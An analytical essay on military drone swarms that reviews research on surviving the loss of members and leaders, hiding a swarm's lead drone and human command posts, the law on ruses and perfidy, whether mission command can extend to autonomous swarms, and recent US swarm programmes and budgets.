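In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) measured how much sharing information helps a group that keeps losing members. They simulated 4 to 20 underwater vehicles searching the seabed with sonar, each in its own strip, and ran every combination of settings 10,000 times. Vehicles disappeared at random, after travelling an average of 10 kilometres at the highest loss rate and 25 kilometres at the lowest.

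Without data sharing, everything a lost vehicle had found disappeared with it, and no other vehicle took over its strip. In one example, losses reduced coverage from 100% to 66%. Sharing data let the survivors rearrange the search. Across all settings, coverage depended mainly on the number of vehicles multiplied by the share of the area one vehicle could search before its likely loss. A small group could therefore match a larger one if its vehicles were faster, had longer-range sonar or survived longer.

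Clark and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of data sharing by multiplying the number of vehicles by any fixed amount, so sharing data was not equivalent to having, for example, 50% more vehicles. This is good evidence that coordination adds something that redundancy alone does not. It is weaker evidence about decapitation, because no vehicle commanded the others and news of each loss reached the whole group instantly. The researchers acknowledge that, in practice, news would spread gradually from one strip to the next.

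### Simulated attacks on chosen members

Huang and colleagues come closer to testing decapitation. They simulated a search-and-rescue swarm of drones and uncrewed boats against an attacker who can see the whole network and either destroy its most important members, including leaders, or cut its most important links. In the model, losing a vehicle also removes its radio and payload, so one strike can interrupt several later parts of the mission.

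The researchers first ranked the swarm's members and links by how much the swarm depended on them. Attacks based on this ranking did more damage than attacks based on an older method, which suggests that the ranking identified the weak points more accurately. The researchers then rearranged the network to protect those points, which reduced the fall in connectivity by around 30%. Connectivity is a score that reflects how many alternative routes the network has. For example, an attack that would have lowered the score from 100 to 60 would instead lower it to about 72. The mission also succeeded more often.

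This is a severe test because the attacker has complete knowledge, whereas a real enemy must first discover which drones matter. The main result concerns connectivity, which makes it easier to replace a leader. The result doesn't show how quickly the swarm would do so or whether its next decisions would be good.

Targeted failures are also useful in training. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* notes that existing methods often assume random or constant failures, which can make groups of machines too cautious. Its training system, MARTA, learns when and where a failure would be most disruptive and simulates faulty behaviour at that point. Groups trained this way were more robust in simulated traffic, robot teamwork, pursuit tasks and battles in the video game StarCraft. A swarm trained only against random failures may have little practice with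 the kind of loss an enemy would choose to inflict.

### Where the 30% and 5% figures come from

According to a literature review posted in August 2026, decentralized swarms stay effective after losing up to 30% of their members, while a loss of 5% can cause a centralized swarm to fail. The sources behind these figures do not support treating them as measured limits.

The 30% figure comes from two simulation studies that the review cites. One disabled 15 of its 50 robots at step 400. The other tested groups of learning machines with 10%, 30% and 50% of their members out of action. The experimenters in both studies chose 30% as a test setting. The review's account of the results gives no reason to think that a swarm that copes with losing 30% would fail at 35%, or that a different design would cope with losing 30%.

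The 5% figure has even less support. The review attributes it to an EE Times article in the body and to the two simulation studies in the conclusion. Vladimir Spinko's *Drone swarms* (2025), a Robot Report article with nearly the same title as the EE Times piece, contains no figure for tolerable losses. The review explains the 5% by saying that pre-programmed drones do not rearrange themselves when one fails. That describes a gap in a fixed formation, such as a light show, where the other drones fly on, rather than the loss of a controller.

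No single percentage can measure decapitation resistance, because the effect of a loss depends on which drones the swarm loses. In the ten-drone star, losing 10% of the drones leaves nine connected drones if the lost one is an outer drone, but nine isolated drones if it is the hub. The comparison between 30% and 5% is therefore unreliable. Decentralized swarms do generally have fewer critical members, but this follows from how they are organised, not from these numbers.

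### What it costs to do without a leader

A swarm takes longer to agree on a decision without a central hub. If one of ten drones acts as the hub, a decision takes 18 messages: nine reports and nine orders. Without a hub, a full exchange takes 90 messages a round, and agreement may take several rounds. Protection against false messages adds more, because the drones have to compare what each of them heard. Drones flying at 20 metres per second cover 100 metres during five seconds of discussion, and the situation may have changed by then.

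An enemy can also detect and jam the messages. Clark and colleagues limited their underwater vehicles to a communication range of one or four metres to make them harder to detect, so neighbours could exchange data only where their strips met. Limiting communication also makes a swarm slower to detect that it has lost a member. Jamming can affect the four methods differently. A swarm that needs six votes may stop when it cannot collect them, while a named successor can take over without the others' agreement, at the risk of creating a second leader.

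Sharing information can also spread mistakes. Suppose one drone misidentifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle and broadcasts the sighting. If two others repeat the report without looking for themselves, the swarm may count three confirmations when only one camera has seen the tractor. A rule that requires several sightings protects against this error only if the sightings are independent.

### From simulation to flight

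Clark and colleagues stress that their scaling laws are mathematical properties of their models, and that testing on real hardware is a separate task. In 2023 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed tracking the positions of many drones in uncontrolled environments as a significant challenge for swarms, and said storms and wildfires could make it harder. A drone that misjudges its neighbours' positions may treat a working neighbour as lost, or collide with one while the group rearranges itself.

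Losses are also much clearer in simulations than they would be in combat. In Lai's model, a failed drone stops moving and transmitting and drops out of the group at once. Real damage is often partial. A drone with a broken camera may still vote, and one with a broken radio may still be flying towards its target while the others reassign that target to another drone.

The models also leave out the human commander. They measure whether a group restores its network, coverage or formation, and count a return to the original task as success. None includes an operator who survives the attack, regains contact and wants the swarm to do something different.

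## What command concealment hides, and from whom

Command concealment means keeping an enemy from learning which person, place or drone is in command. It may prevent the loss of a leader, which a swarm would otherwise have to survive by finding a replacement. Huang and colleagues gave their simulated attacker complete knowledge, which concealment tries to deny a real enemy.

An armed force may want to hide which drone leads, where the human commanders are, or which state or unit ordered the attack. Each can stay hidden when the others do not:

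- An army sends ten drones from an airfield that the enemy watches by satellite. The enemy knows which state sent them and where their commander sits, but cannot tell which drone the other nine follow.
- A Ukrainian crew flies a single drone from a cellar. The Russian soldiers under attack know which army they are fighting, and there is no lead drone to find, but they do not know which cellar to hit.
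- Police arrest two men beside a van from which unmarked drones have just taken off. The police have the operators, but a middleman hired the men, and they do not know which government paid him.

A swarm with no lead drone to hide still has human commanders, who chose its task and area and decided when to launch it. Some of its drones may also matter more than others. *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams* (Zheng, Panerati and colleagues, 2019) points out that even in some designs without a leader, only a few robots receive orders directly and pass them on. An enemy who identifies those few can disrupt the mission almost as easily as by finding a leader.

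### Hiding the lead drone from a machine

An observer may still recognise a swarm's leader by how it flies, even if all the drones look alike. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a flock could fly in a way that hid which drone was leading. They simulated nine quadcopters, and only the leader had the route. The other eight reacted to their neighbours, and the leader never identified itself to them.

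The observer was a neural network that identified the likely leader from the exact positions of all nine drones over five seconds. It was right 86.9% of the time against flocks that the researchers had tuned by hand, compared with about 11% for a random guess.

The researchers then changed how the leader and followers moved, favouring flights in which the flock stayed together and on course but misled the observer. The observer kept learning from the new flights, so the flock could not rely on one way of misleading it. In all, the flocks made 1,500 three-minute flights along straight, wavy and zigzag routes. The concealed flocks tended to fly slightly slower and less smoothly, and the leader was harder to hide on routes made up of straight lines. The researchers concluded that a flock could hide its leader well and still fly well, although they had expected better concealment to make it fly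 worse.

The researchers measured concealment with a score based on the observer's errors, which can't be converted into a percentage and compared with the original 86.9%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that concealment is possible than of how much it helps. The researchers also call their observer powerful but "not a very realistic one", since it saw every drone perfectly. A camera on the ground would see the flock from one side, and some drones would block its view of others. That should make concealment easier, but a real enemy can also use human observers, who may notice different things.

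### Hiding the lead drone from people

In *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Deka, Luo and colleagues (2021) added human observers. The US Navy's and Air Force's research offices funded the work. The team simulated six robots that did not communicate, travelling to a goal that only the leader knew. Before any attempt at concealment, the team's best machine observer identified the leader 99% of the time. The team then trained the robots to reach the goal while misleading that observer. In one example, a follower appeared to be in front while the real leader travelled behind it.

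About 30 people watched 50 videos of each method and tried to name the leader. The new method made this harder. The team also adapted the method of Zheng and colleagues to the same task, but its leader was clearly ahead of the rest, so people identified it more accurately than the leader of a learned swarm not trained for concealment.

*Human vs. Deep Neural Network Performance at a Leader Identification Task*, a companion paper by Deka, Sycara and colleagues, reports the accuracy figures. Eighty people recruited online each judged 50 clips of 10 to 13 seconds, and a machine observer judged the same clips.

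| Condition | People who named the leader correctly | Machine accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The swarm does not try to hide its leader | 60% | 86% |
| The swarm has learned to hide its leader, and the machine has not adapted | 33% | 13% |
| Swarm and machine both keep adapting (three versions) | 55%, about 30% and 58% | 21%, 16% and 36% |

Concealment nearly halved human accuracy, but it reduced the machine's accuracy far more. If these swarms also had six robots, a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. People would still have been right about twice as often as chance, but the machine would have done worse than chance, which suggests that the swarm was misleading it into picking the wrong robot.

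The last row, in which the swarm faced a machine that kept learning, is less encouraging for anyone who wants to hide a leader. People recovered most of their accuracy in two of the three versions. The swarm had learned to deceive a particular machine, and some of what deceived it was apparently obvious to people. In the first two conditions, people and the machine tended to be right about the same clips. That overlap disappeared when both sides adapted, so an enemy who combined human and machine judgment might do better than with either alone.

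These percentages are only a rough guide to battlefield performance. The participants earned one dollar for half an hour's work and had three practice rounds, so trained soldiers might do better. The comparison between people and machine is also imperfect, because a person gave one answer per clip, while the machine's score was the share of the clip during which its answer was correct. The three versions in the last row were among the most favourable the researchers obtained, so they do not represent an average.

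### When the observer interferes

An enemy can also look for the leader from inside the swarm. Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025), in *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, trained a robot to move in among a group, make its members swerve and work out from their reactions which one leads. They trained it on groups of 15 and tested it on groups of 19, where a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. The robot found the leader in 75.8% of 1,000 simulated trials. The figure fell only to 70.7% when the group could move faster than the robot.

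The intruder also tended to be less confident when it was wrong, so an attacker with only one missile could wait for a more confident answer before firing.

Bachoumas and Artemiadis repeated the exercise with seven small wheeled robots in an arena about five metres long. In the trial they describe in most detail, the intruder lost sight of two followers partway through, and its confidence in the correct leader dropped from 93% to about 41% before recovering. However, cameras around the arena supplied exact positions, and the robots were much slower than drones.

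Nobody had trained these groups to hide their leader, so the results do not show that probing defeats concealment. The simulated leader also influenced every follower, however far away, which may have made it easier to find. Bachoumas and Artemiadis suggest using their intruder to train swarms to hide. The experiment by Deka and colleagues suggests that a swarm trained this way may learn to fool the intruder without getting better at hiding its leader from other observers.

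Hiding the network does not necessarily hide the leader either. Matmon and Zelazo (2025) showed mathematically in *Fiedler-Based Characterization and Identification of Leaders in Semi-Autonomous Networks* that, for some networks, an observer can identify the leaders from the members' speeds once the group has settled into steady motion, without knowing who communicates with whom. They checked the method only on numerical examples, but it suggests that silent or encrypted radios cannot protect a leader whose movements the enemy can track.

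The leader's identity can be hidden even from the drones that follow it. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) describes how five drones flew through obstacles without radio contact between them. One drone had the destination. The others used laser sensors to keep up with the group and had no information about the goal or which drone was leading. The aim was to cope with jamming, not to deceive anyone, but an enemy who captured a follower would not find the leader's identity stored in it.

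The observers in all these experiments tried to identify the leader from movement. Radio transmissions could also reveal a lead drone that exchanges messages with a distant base, and then disguising its movement would achieve little.

### Hiding the human commanders

Armies were trying to hide their headquarters long before they had drone swarms, and the war in Ukraine has made this more urgent. An article from a US Army journal, reproduced by The Cove (2024), the Australian Army's professional education site, put Russian losses at more than 1,500 officers, including ten generals and 152 colonels and lieutenant colonels. Not all of them died in command posts, and some observers partly blamed the losses on Russia's poor training and communications, problems another army might not have.

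The US Army has since drawn on Ukrainian experience. *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces* (Ullrich and Moriarty 2024) includes advice from a Ukrainian manual for battalion command posts, which treats avoiding detection as the basis of safety. In 2026 the Army issued a doctrine note on command posts. Its summary of the note, *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (DVIDS 2026), describes a move from one large, static headquarters to a network of smaller sites. Commanders have to balance eight factors, including mobility, dispersion and how visible a site is to enemy sensors.

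Dispersion and concealment are separate protections. If a headquarters divides its work among ten sites and each can take over from another, it can survive losing one even when the enemy knows where all ten are. Concealment makes the first hit less likely but does not replace a site that the enemy finds and hits. The new American approach combines the two.

DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* (2026) followed the US 4th Infantry Division as it tried this in Colorado in May 2026. A year earlier the division had fought from three large command posts, mainly because its satellite dishes were there. Now its staff worked from small sites spread across the plain, and its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, had a mobile headquarters in an armoured vehicle that was meant to look like any other unit to enemy sensors.

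The exercise was not a severe test. DefenseScoop's reporter saw one drone in two days and found no unit with its own defences against drones. Justin Lynch, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, argued that setting up a site in about 30 minutes, as one unit did, would not help much against an enemy who can find and strike a target within seconds. He doubted that dispersion and mobility would be enough without other protection.

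Spreading people out also makes their work harder. An article on War on the Rocks acknowledges that a large command post helps a staff plan together, and says such posts remain common in US training because exercises reward staff work more than survival. A U.S. Army (2026) bulletin warns against training for large-scale war with tactics designed for counterinsurgency, and names command post survival as a recurring lesson from Ukraine. In Colorado, an officer who passed on targets could only guess where the colleagues receiving them were. He was content because they could reach each other by chat and voice, but if the network had failed, he couldn't have walked over to their tent. A swarm operator in the same position might not know whom to ask for permission to call off an attack.

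### Lawful ruses and perfidy

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, allows a good deal of deception. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. A ruse misleads the enemy about the military situation, such as where a headquarters is. Perfidy, by contrast, invites the enemy to believe that someone has legal protection, as a civilian or a wounded soldier does, with the intention of betraying that belief. The law prohibits killing or injuring an enemy by perfidy, and the Protocol also prohibits capturing one that way.

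Under these rules, hiding which drone leads is a lawful ruse. Every drone in the swarm is a military target, so making the leader fly like a follower does not feign protected status. Decoy command posts and nets over real ones are also lawful. But putting a false red cross on a command vehicle misuses a protected emblem, even if nobody dies as a result. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a worked legal example from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, therefore examines perfidy and the misuse of emblems as separate violations.

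Keeping quiet about which state ordered an attack is not perfidy, because silence does not lead the enemy to believe that anyone is protected under the law of war. But putting a neutral country's flag on the drones would be unlawful. A state can also keep its commanders' names from the enemy while preserving records for later investigators.

Human commanders are the hardest case because some of the best hiding places are among civilians. Lynch told DefenseScoop that some of the most successful command posts had moved underground and dispersed across towns, where radio signals and ordinary activity mask them. Yet the law requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military targets in or near densely populated areas and to move civilians away from such targets.

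A command post in an apartment block is a military target. The civilians living there keep their protection, so an attacker must weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage, but the attack can be lawful even if some of them die. Commanders have to keep military targets away from civilians only "as far as feasible", since an army defending a city cannot always leave it. They have much less excuse if they chose the block because they expected the people inside to deter an attack, since using civilians as human shields is prohibited outright.

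### Drones in civilian trucks

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine hid attack drones in cargo trucks near Russian airbases and launched them from the trucks to destroy aircraft. It then claimed the attack openly, so it had hidden the operation only until launch.

The aircraft were lawful targets, so the legal problem is the truck. *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, found that the law is surprisingly tolerant of armies using civilian objects. A truck that carries weapons becomes a military target. The analysis leaves open whether the disguise was perfidious.

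There is a reasonable argument that it was perfidy. Guards let such a truck pass because it looks civilian, and the attacker counts on that. But perfidy requires a death, an injury or, under the Protocol, a capture, so destroying empty aircraft would not be enough. If the drones killed a mechanic, lawyers would have to decide whether the disguise caused the death or merely brought the weapons within range. The Lieber Institute post *I Spy* treats remoteness and proximate cause, meaning how directly the deception led to the harm, as relevant to the crime.

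If soldiers dressed as truck drivers approached the gate and shot the guards who came to check their papers, that would be perfidy, because the guards died trusting that the drivers were civilians. Hiding the drones in a military truck under camouflage netting would be a lawful ruse. The truck near the airbase falls between these cases, and the case for calling it perfidy looks weak as long as the drones fly openly and attack only equipment.

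Ukraine reportedly used Russian civilian drivers who did not know what they were carrying. Such drivers have not chosen to take part in the fighting, but they are driving a military target. The Lieber Institute's analysis notes that this could raise the question of human shielding.

Other drivers may be at risk later. FPRI's *Fighting Irregular Wars* (2025) explains that soldiers who have met a false surrender will be hostile to the next white flag. It cites the Franco-Prussian War and the early First World War, when real and imagined attacks by guerrillas in civilian clothes shaped how German forces treated civilians. Hiding drones in a cargo truck can have a similar effect, even if it is a lawful ruse rather than perfidy, because a guard who has heard of the attack has reason to fear the next truck.

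## Whether mission command can be extended to machines

Subordinates receive no new orders when their commander is killed or stays off the radio to avoid detection. Armies addressed this problem long before they had drones by developing mission command, in which commanders state the aim and leave subordinates to choose the means. Military writers often justify distributed swarms by analogy, reasoning that if a lieutenant can carry on sensibly after losing contact with headquarters, a swarm could too.

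### Orders that state the aim

Mission command comes from Prussia, whose army rethought how it gave orders after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, believed that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to the officers on the spot. German regulations adopted the approach in 1888.

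The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) sets out an American version of mission command. Commanders write a short statement of intent, giving the operation's purpose and the result they want, which soldiers two levels down should be able to remember. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise it no longer suits the situation, then adapt it to serve the intent and report the change when they can. If time permits, they consult their commander first, but they "must depart from their orders when they are unable to contact their commander". This rule concerns plans that have stopped working, so a lieutenant whose radio fails while the plan is going well can continue with it.

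One of the manual's examples is an American attack in the Argonne Forest on 8 October 1918. German fire killed a platoon leader, and a sergeant took over and sent a small party to get behind the machine guns. The party captured about 70 Germans before another machine gun killed six of the Americans and wounded three. Corporal Alvin York, the highest-ranking man still unhurt, took charge of the remaining seven and attacked the gun himself. A swarm with a list of successors could reproduce those changes of leader. Deciding what to do next, as York did with about 70 prisoners to guard, would be much harder for it.

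Army commanders are supposed to decide how much freedom to give a unit by weighing its training, the level of trust and how legally or ethically ambiguous the task is. An air assault, for example, needs tighter control than a pursuit. Mission command is difficult even among people. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, drew on 52 student research projects and reported that the Army had struggled to use mission command outside tactical operations, partly because of bureaucracy.

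### Centralized control and decentralized execution

Air forces have their own formula, "centralized control and decentralized execution", which American commanders adopted during the Second World War when they stopped parcelling out aircraft in small groups. A senior air commander sets priorities for the whole force, because aircraft can strike anywhere in a theatre of war, and subordinates decide how to carry out each mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) gives the example of General George Kenney, who faced long distances and poor communications in the south-west Pacific. He assigned units, missions and areas to his task forces, then left the detailed planning to commanders he trusted.

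The same publication gives an example of the harm that keeping decisions at the top can do. In March 1994 Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French peacekeepers near Bihac. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes, but the UN official whose approval they needed took several hours to give it. Many French soldiers were injured in the meantime, and further delays led to the mission's cancellation. This is a strong argument for giving authority to someone closer to the fight, but it doesn't show that a machine could hold that authority.

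In 2021 the Air Force changed the formula to "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution", as it announced in *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution*. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), "distributed control" means that the senior air commander distributes authority to subordinate commanders, who may use it to keep operations going when communications fail. The term does not refer to a leaderless swarm, although it sounds as if it could. The Air Force still prefers centralized control and distributes it only under certain conditions.

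The 2025 doctrine also rejects a form of delegation that would suit a swarm well. In recent operations, commanders had treated decentralized execution as a kind of contract in the form "if this, then you can do that". Such a list of conditions and permitted responses is the most obvious way to instruct a machine, but the U.S. Air Force wants subordinates to have more latitude to adapt their tasks to the commander's intent. What the Air Force calls conditions-based authorities are a closer fit. Commanders write these into plans in advance, often for a limited time. They are a form of pre-delegation, meaning authority given before launch for later use, but the doctrine gives them to people.

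*Distributed Judgment* (2026), published by the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, argues that practice has fallen behind doctrine and calls for more pre-delegation. Its historical models, the Battle of Britain and the Normandy landings, combined closely shared information with decentralized decisions. A swarm that has lost its link makes decentralized decisions without that shared information.

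Official doctrine on drones still lags behind their use. According to the U.S. Army announcement *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026), the Army now gives soldiers new drones first and writes doctrine from their experience. It updated its main operations manual in March 2025, partly to deal with constant observation from the air. A year later, its manual on the tactical use of small drones was still forthcoming. The announcement mentions neither swarms nor what a drone should do after losing its operator.

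### Officers who apply the idea to swarms

Serving officers have gone further than official doctrine, in papers that present their own views. Enloe, a US Air Force captain, argues for self-reliant drones in *Designing for Doctrine*, an article for an Air University journal. He objects to swarms that need constant instructions, because nobody can give them a mission-type order, and to swarms whose members need constant data from one another, because they may fail when communications degrade. His drones would navigate for themselves and follow simple flocking rules. If they lost contact, they would carry on with the order they already had.

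Enloe also wants operators to be able to reroute the swarm in flight, but he does not explain how they would do so without a link. His comparison with human pilots covers only flying skills, such as following a coastline without GPS or avoiding nearby aircraft without an order. A drone could have both skills and still be unable to decide whether to attack.

*Swarm Weapons* (Williams, 2018), a US Air Force major's student monograph at a US Army school, contains the closest parallel with mission command. It proposes that an operator would give a swarm a mission order, which would switch the drones from one set of rules to another, just as a commander gives a unit a task and rules of engagement without managing every soldier.

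Williams simulated a search for 200 targets over two hours. A swarm of 800 drones found and destroyed 55% of them, while 1,000 drones with the same equipment but no communication destroyed 47%. The swarm did better partly because surviving drones filled the gaps left by losses. The result comes from one design in its author's own simulation, but it suggests that a swarm can adapt how it carries out a task.

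The swarm was less good at recognising deception. If no human was involved, an enemy could arrange targets and threats to lure it into a trap. Williams therefore had a person approve targets, and a drone that found a target waited for that person's decision. A drone that lost contact with the person would presumably keep waiting. The parallel with mission command therefore no longer holds when contact is lost, which is when a human subordinate would need to use the most initiative.

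In *Drone Swarms*, an earlier monograph from the same school, US Army major Sanders (2017) recommended a joint doctrine for swarms and more study of how people and drones work together. He expected humans to remain the decision makers for the foreseeable future because law, ethics and politics did not allow full autonomy. He treated jamming, hijacking and loss of operator control as vulnerabilities, but recommended no rule for what a swarm should do after them.

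*Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems* (Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues, 2022) surveys research on swarming and counter-swarming for the Australian Army's research centre. It recommends experiments to develop swarm doctrine and research into how an enemy might counter a swarm. It cites evidence that one person can effectively control a swarm of up to 80 members, so larger swarms may need some delegation even when communications are perfect.

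Hepworth and colleagues describe a simulated search-and-rescue swarm in which failures of navigation and communications could cause unwanted group behaviour. The researcher studying it corrected the problems he found by adding fail-safe behaviours, which are actions a drone falls back on when something goes wrong. A typical fail-safe, such as flying home, has the drone use less initiative when it loses contact. This is close to the opposite of mission command, under which a lieutenant who loses contact is supposed to use more.

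Some writers would keep people as both commanders and subordinates and use AI to help them communicate. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes that AI condense field reports for senior commanders and turn their decisions into concise guidance for people at the front.

### A lieutenant and a swarm with the same order

The analogy depends on a subordinate who, like a lieutenant, understands the aim, can judge when circumstances have changed, can refuse an unlawful order and can face punishment. Suppose a commander orders a lieutenant to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a bridge until noon so that a retreating battalion can escape, and gives a swarm the same task at a second bridge. Both lose contact with the commander at eight in the morning.

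The lieutenant knows why the bridge matters. If the enemy starts building another crossing a kilometre upstream, she can send soldiers there, although her orders mention only the bridge. If she sees that the battalion has escaped by ten, she has no reason to keep fighting. The swarm has only a location, a description of the vehicles and a time limit. Its designers can add a rule about a second crossing, but only if they think of it beforehand. A more capable AI model might infer the need to cover a second crossing from a plain statement of the aim, but the commander would still need to check its interpretation before launch.

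A human commander can check whether a subordinate understands the purpose of an order by asking. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman what he wanted done and asked for a plan, and Sherman's reply showed that he had grasped the purpose. Hepworth and colleagues describe a proposed system in which an operator could similarly ask a swarm how it would reach its goal. They contrast this with a proposal that treats the swarm as an extension of the operator's nervous system. Mission command would be the wrong model for that kind of swarm, because it would be more like a part of the operator's body than a subordinate.

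The lieutenant and the swarm are more evenly matched at judging changed circumstances. A swarm may notice a lost drone or a blocked route and rearrange itself faster than a platoon would. But at nine o'clock buses full of refugees might join the traffic, or the two governments might agree a ceasefire. The lieutenant can question a driver or hear the news on a civilian radio, while the swarm can respond only to what its sensors detect and its software recognises. Lieutenants make mistakes too, especially when they are tired or frightened, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once, as drones that share software can.

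The lieutenant has a duty to refuse an order to shoot prisoners. Some soldiers obey such orders anyway, and prohibitions built into a swarm, such as a ban on attacks inside a marked hospital zone, could work more reliably. But a swarm without a link receives no new orders. It is more likely to be carrying out an order that was lawful at launch and has since become unlawful to continue, for example because the crews of the vehicles have climbed out and surrendered. The lieutenant can stop firing when she sees this, but the swarm would have to recognise the surrender, and an enemy who knew which signal stopped it could fake that signal.

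A commander can trust a lieutenant with freedom partly because a court martial can punish her if she abuses it, but nobody can punish a swarm. Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so a human commander still has to answer for the swarm's actions. The U.S. Air Force warns that commanders who have to answer for things reasonably beyond their control tend to withhold authority from subordinates. A commander who has to answer for swarm actions beyond their control would have good reason to give the swarm very little freedom.

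### Tasks that need no judgement

The best reply is that people could settle the important questions before launching a swarm, as they do with a guided missile, so the swarm would not need to understand the campaign as a lieutenant does. They could give it a task with limits on where it may go, for how long and what it may do there. Enloe's proposal works best when read this way, because his drones need only simple rules for navigation and spacing.

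How many missions this covers depends on what could change after launch and how much harm a mistake would cause.

| Mission | What might change after the link fails | Is a bounded task enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies to a marked site | The enemy captures the site | Usually, since the main loss is the cargo |
| Searching an area with cameras | The area stops mattering | Usually, if the drones return at a set time |
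| Striking a radar a few minutes' flight away | Civilians arrive beside it | Often, if people checked the site just before launch |
| Keeping enemy drones out of closed airspace | A civilian or friendly aircraft enters | Only if the swarm can reliably tell aircraft apart |
| Attacking vehicles on a road for several hours | Refugees appear, crews surrender or a ceasefire begins | No |

Enloe suggests that his swarms would suit area denial, which means keeping an enemy out of a region. That could mean guarding an empty patch of sky or attacking vehicles on a busy road, and giving a swarm a bounded task is much easier to justify in the sky. The time since launch also matters. A radar that was a lawful target when the swarm took off probably still is five minutes later, but the commander can be much less sure after the drones have circled for six hours.

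The reply justifies many uses of swarms by giving up the analogy with mission command. An order to attack one type of radar, inside one area, before noon is the "if this, then you can do that" arrangement that the Air Force distinguishes from mission command. Such an order is acceptable, since armies control some human operations just as tightly. But supporters of such orders can't also promise that the swarm will use initiative when the plan fails. If the radar has moved a kilometre outside the permitted area, the swarm should leave it alone, and a commander who wants the swarm to follow it is again asking for the judgement expected of a lieutenant.

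## How far real systems distribute command

To judge how far a system distributes command, it helps to know what people decide, what the drones decide together, and what happens if the enemy kills the operator or shoots down the lead drone. Developers and armed forces usually describe who decides what in some detail but say much less about what happens after such a loss. Many of these descriptions come from companies that sell the systems.

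### Early American tests

In October 2016, three US Navy jets released Perdix, a swarm of 103 micro-drones, over California. The swarm needed a block of airspace instead of flight plans. People set its tasks, and the drones worked out their own formation. William Roper, who ran the Pentagon office behind the test, said the swarm had no leader and could adapt as drones joined or left. Losing any one drone should therefore have mattered little. However, the drones were unarmed, and nobody was trying to stop them.

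Other American tests of that decade gave the machines fewer decisions to make. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, the Navy's SWARM project put about a dozen autonomous boats through very simple manoeuvres, and its LOCUST project used choreographed ones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest for the US military academies in which two swarms of 25 aircraft fought each other in a version of capture the flag. The drones flew autonomously but used tactics the cadets had designed, according to I-Connect007's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities*.

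DARPA dealt with the loss of the operator more directly in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. In tests in Arizona in 2018, human commanders gave objectives to a group of real and simulated drones. DARPA reported that when communications failed, the drones kept to the intent of the mission plan and pursued its objectives without live human direction. This is one of the clearest official accounts of drones continuing without a commander. "Intent" here means the objectives in the plan, which is much narrower than what a military officer means by the term. DARPA's account covers the loss of a communications link, but not the loss of a drone on which the others depended.

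### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Pentagon's next large effort, Replicator, focused mainly on the quantity of drones. It began in 2023 as a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones to counter China, but it missed its August 2025 target. The Pentagon dissolved it later that year and moved its work into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to Defense One (2026).

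For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG received in fiscal 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said this might be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The comparison exaggerates the growth because the request is not a budget for swarm research. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it brings together $53.6 billion for all unmanned efforts, including purchases, training and maintenance.

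DAWG may not get the full amount. The administration wanted part of its defence budget to come from a separate $350 billion bill. In November 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators instead proposed moving nearly $69 billion of one-time requests into the regular defence bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

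Meanwhile, the organisation that buys and manages the drones is becoming more centralised. In his Senate testimony as DAWG's director, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, Marks (2026) cited Russia's Rubicon centre as an example of a command structure built to field autonomous weapons quickly. The Pentagon now plans to put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027.

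The way buying is organized does not determine who commands a swarm in flight. Either a single headquarters or a loose collection of units could buy swarms that have no leader or swarms that depend on one operator.

### The $100 million Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026, DAWG, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, launched a contest offering up to $100 million for software that lets people direct many kinds of drone at once. The contest is the clearest sign of how the Pentagon wants people to command swarms. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, said he wanted people to give orders in plain language, stating the effects they wanted, the limits, the timing and the priorities, rather than having to click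 through menus or program behaviours.

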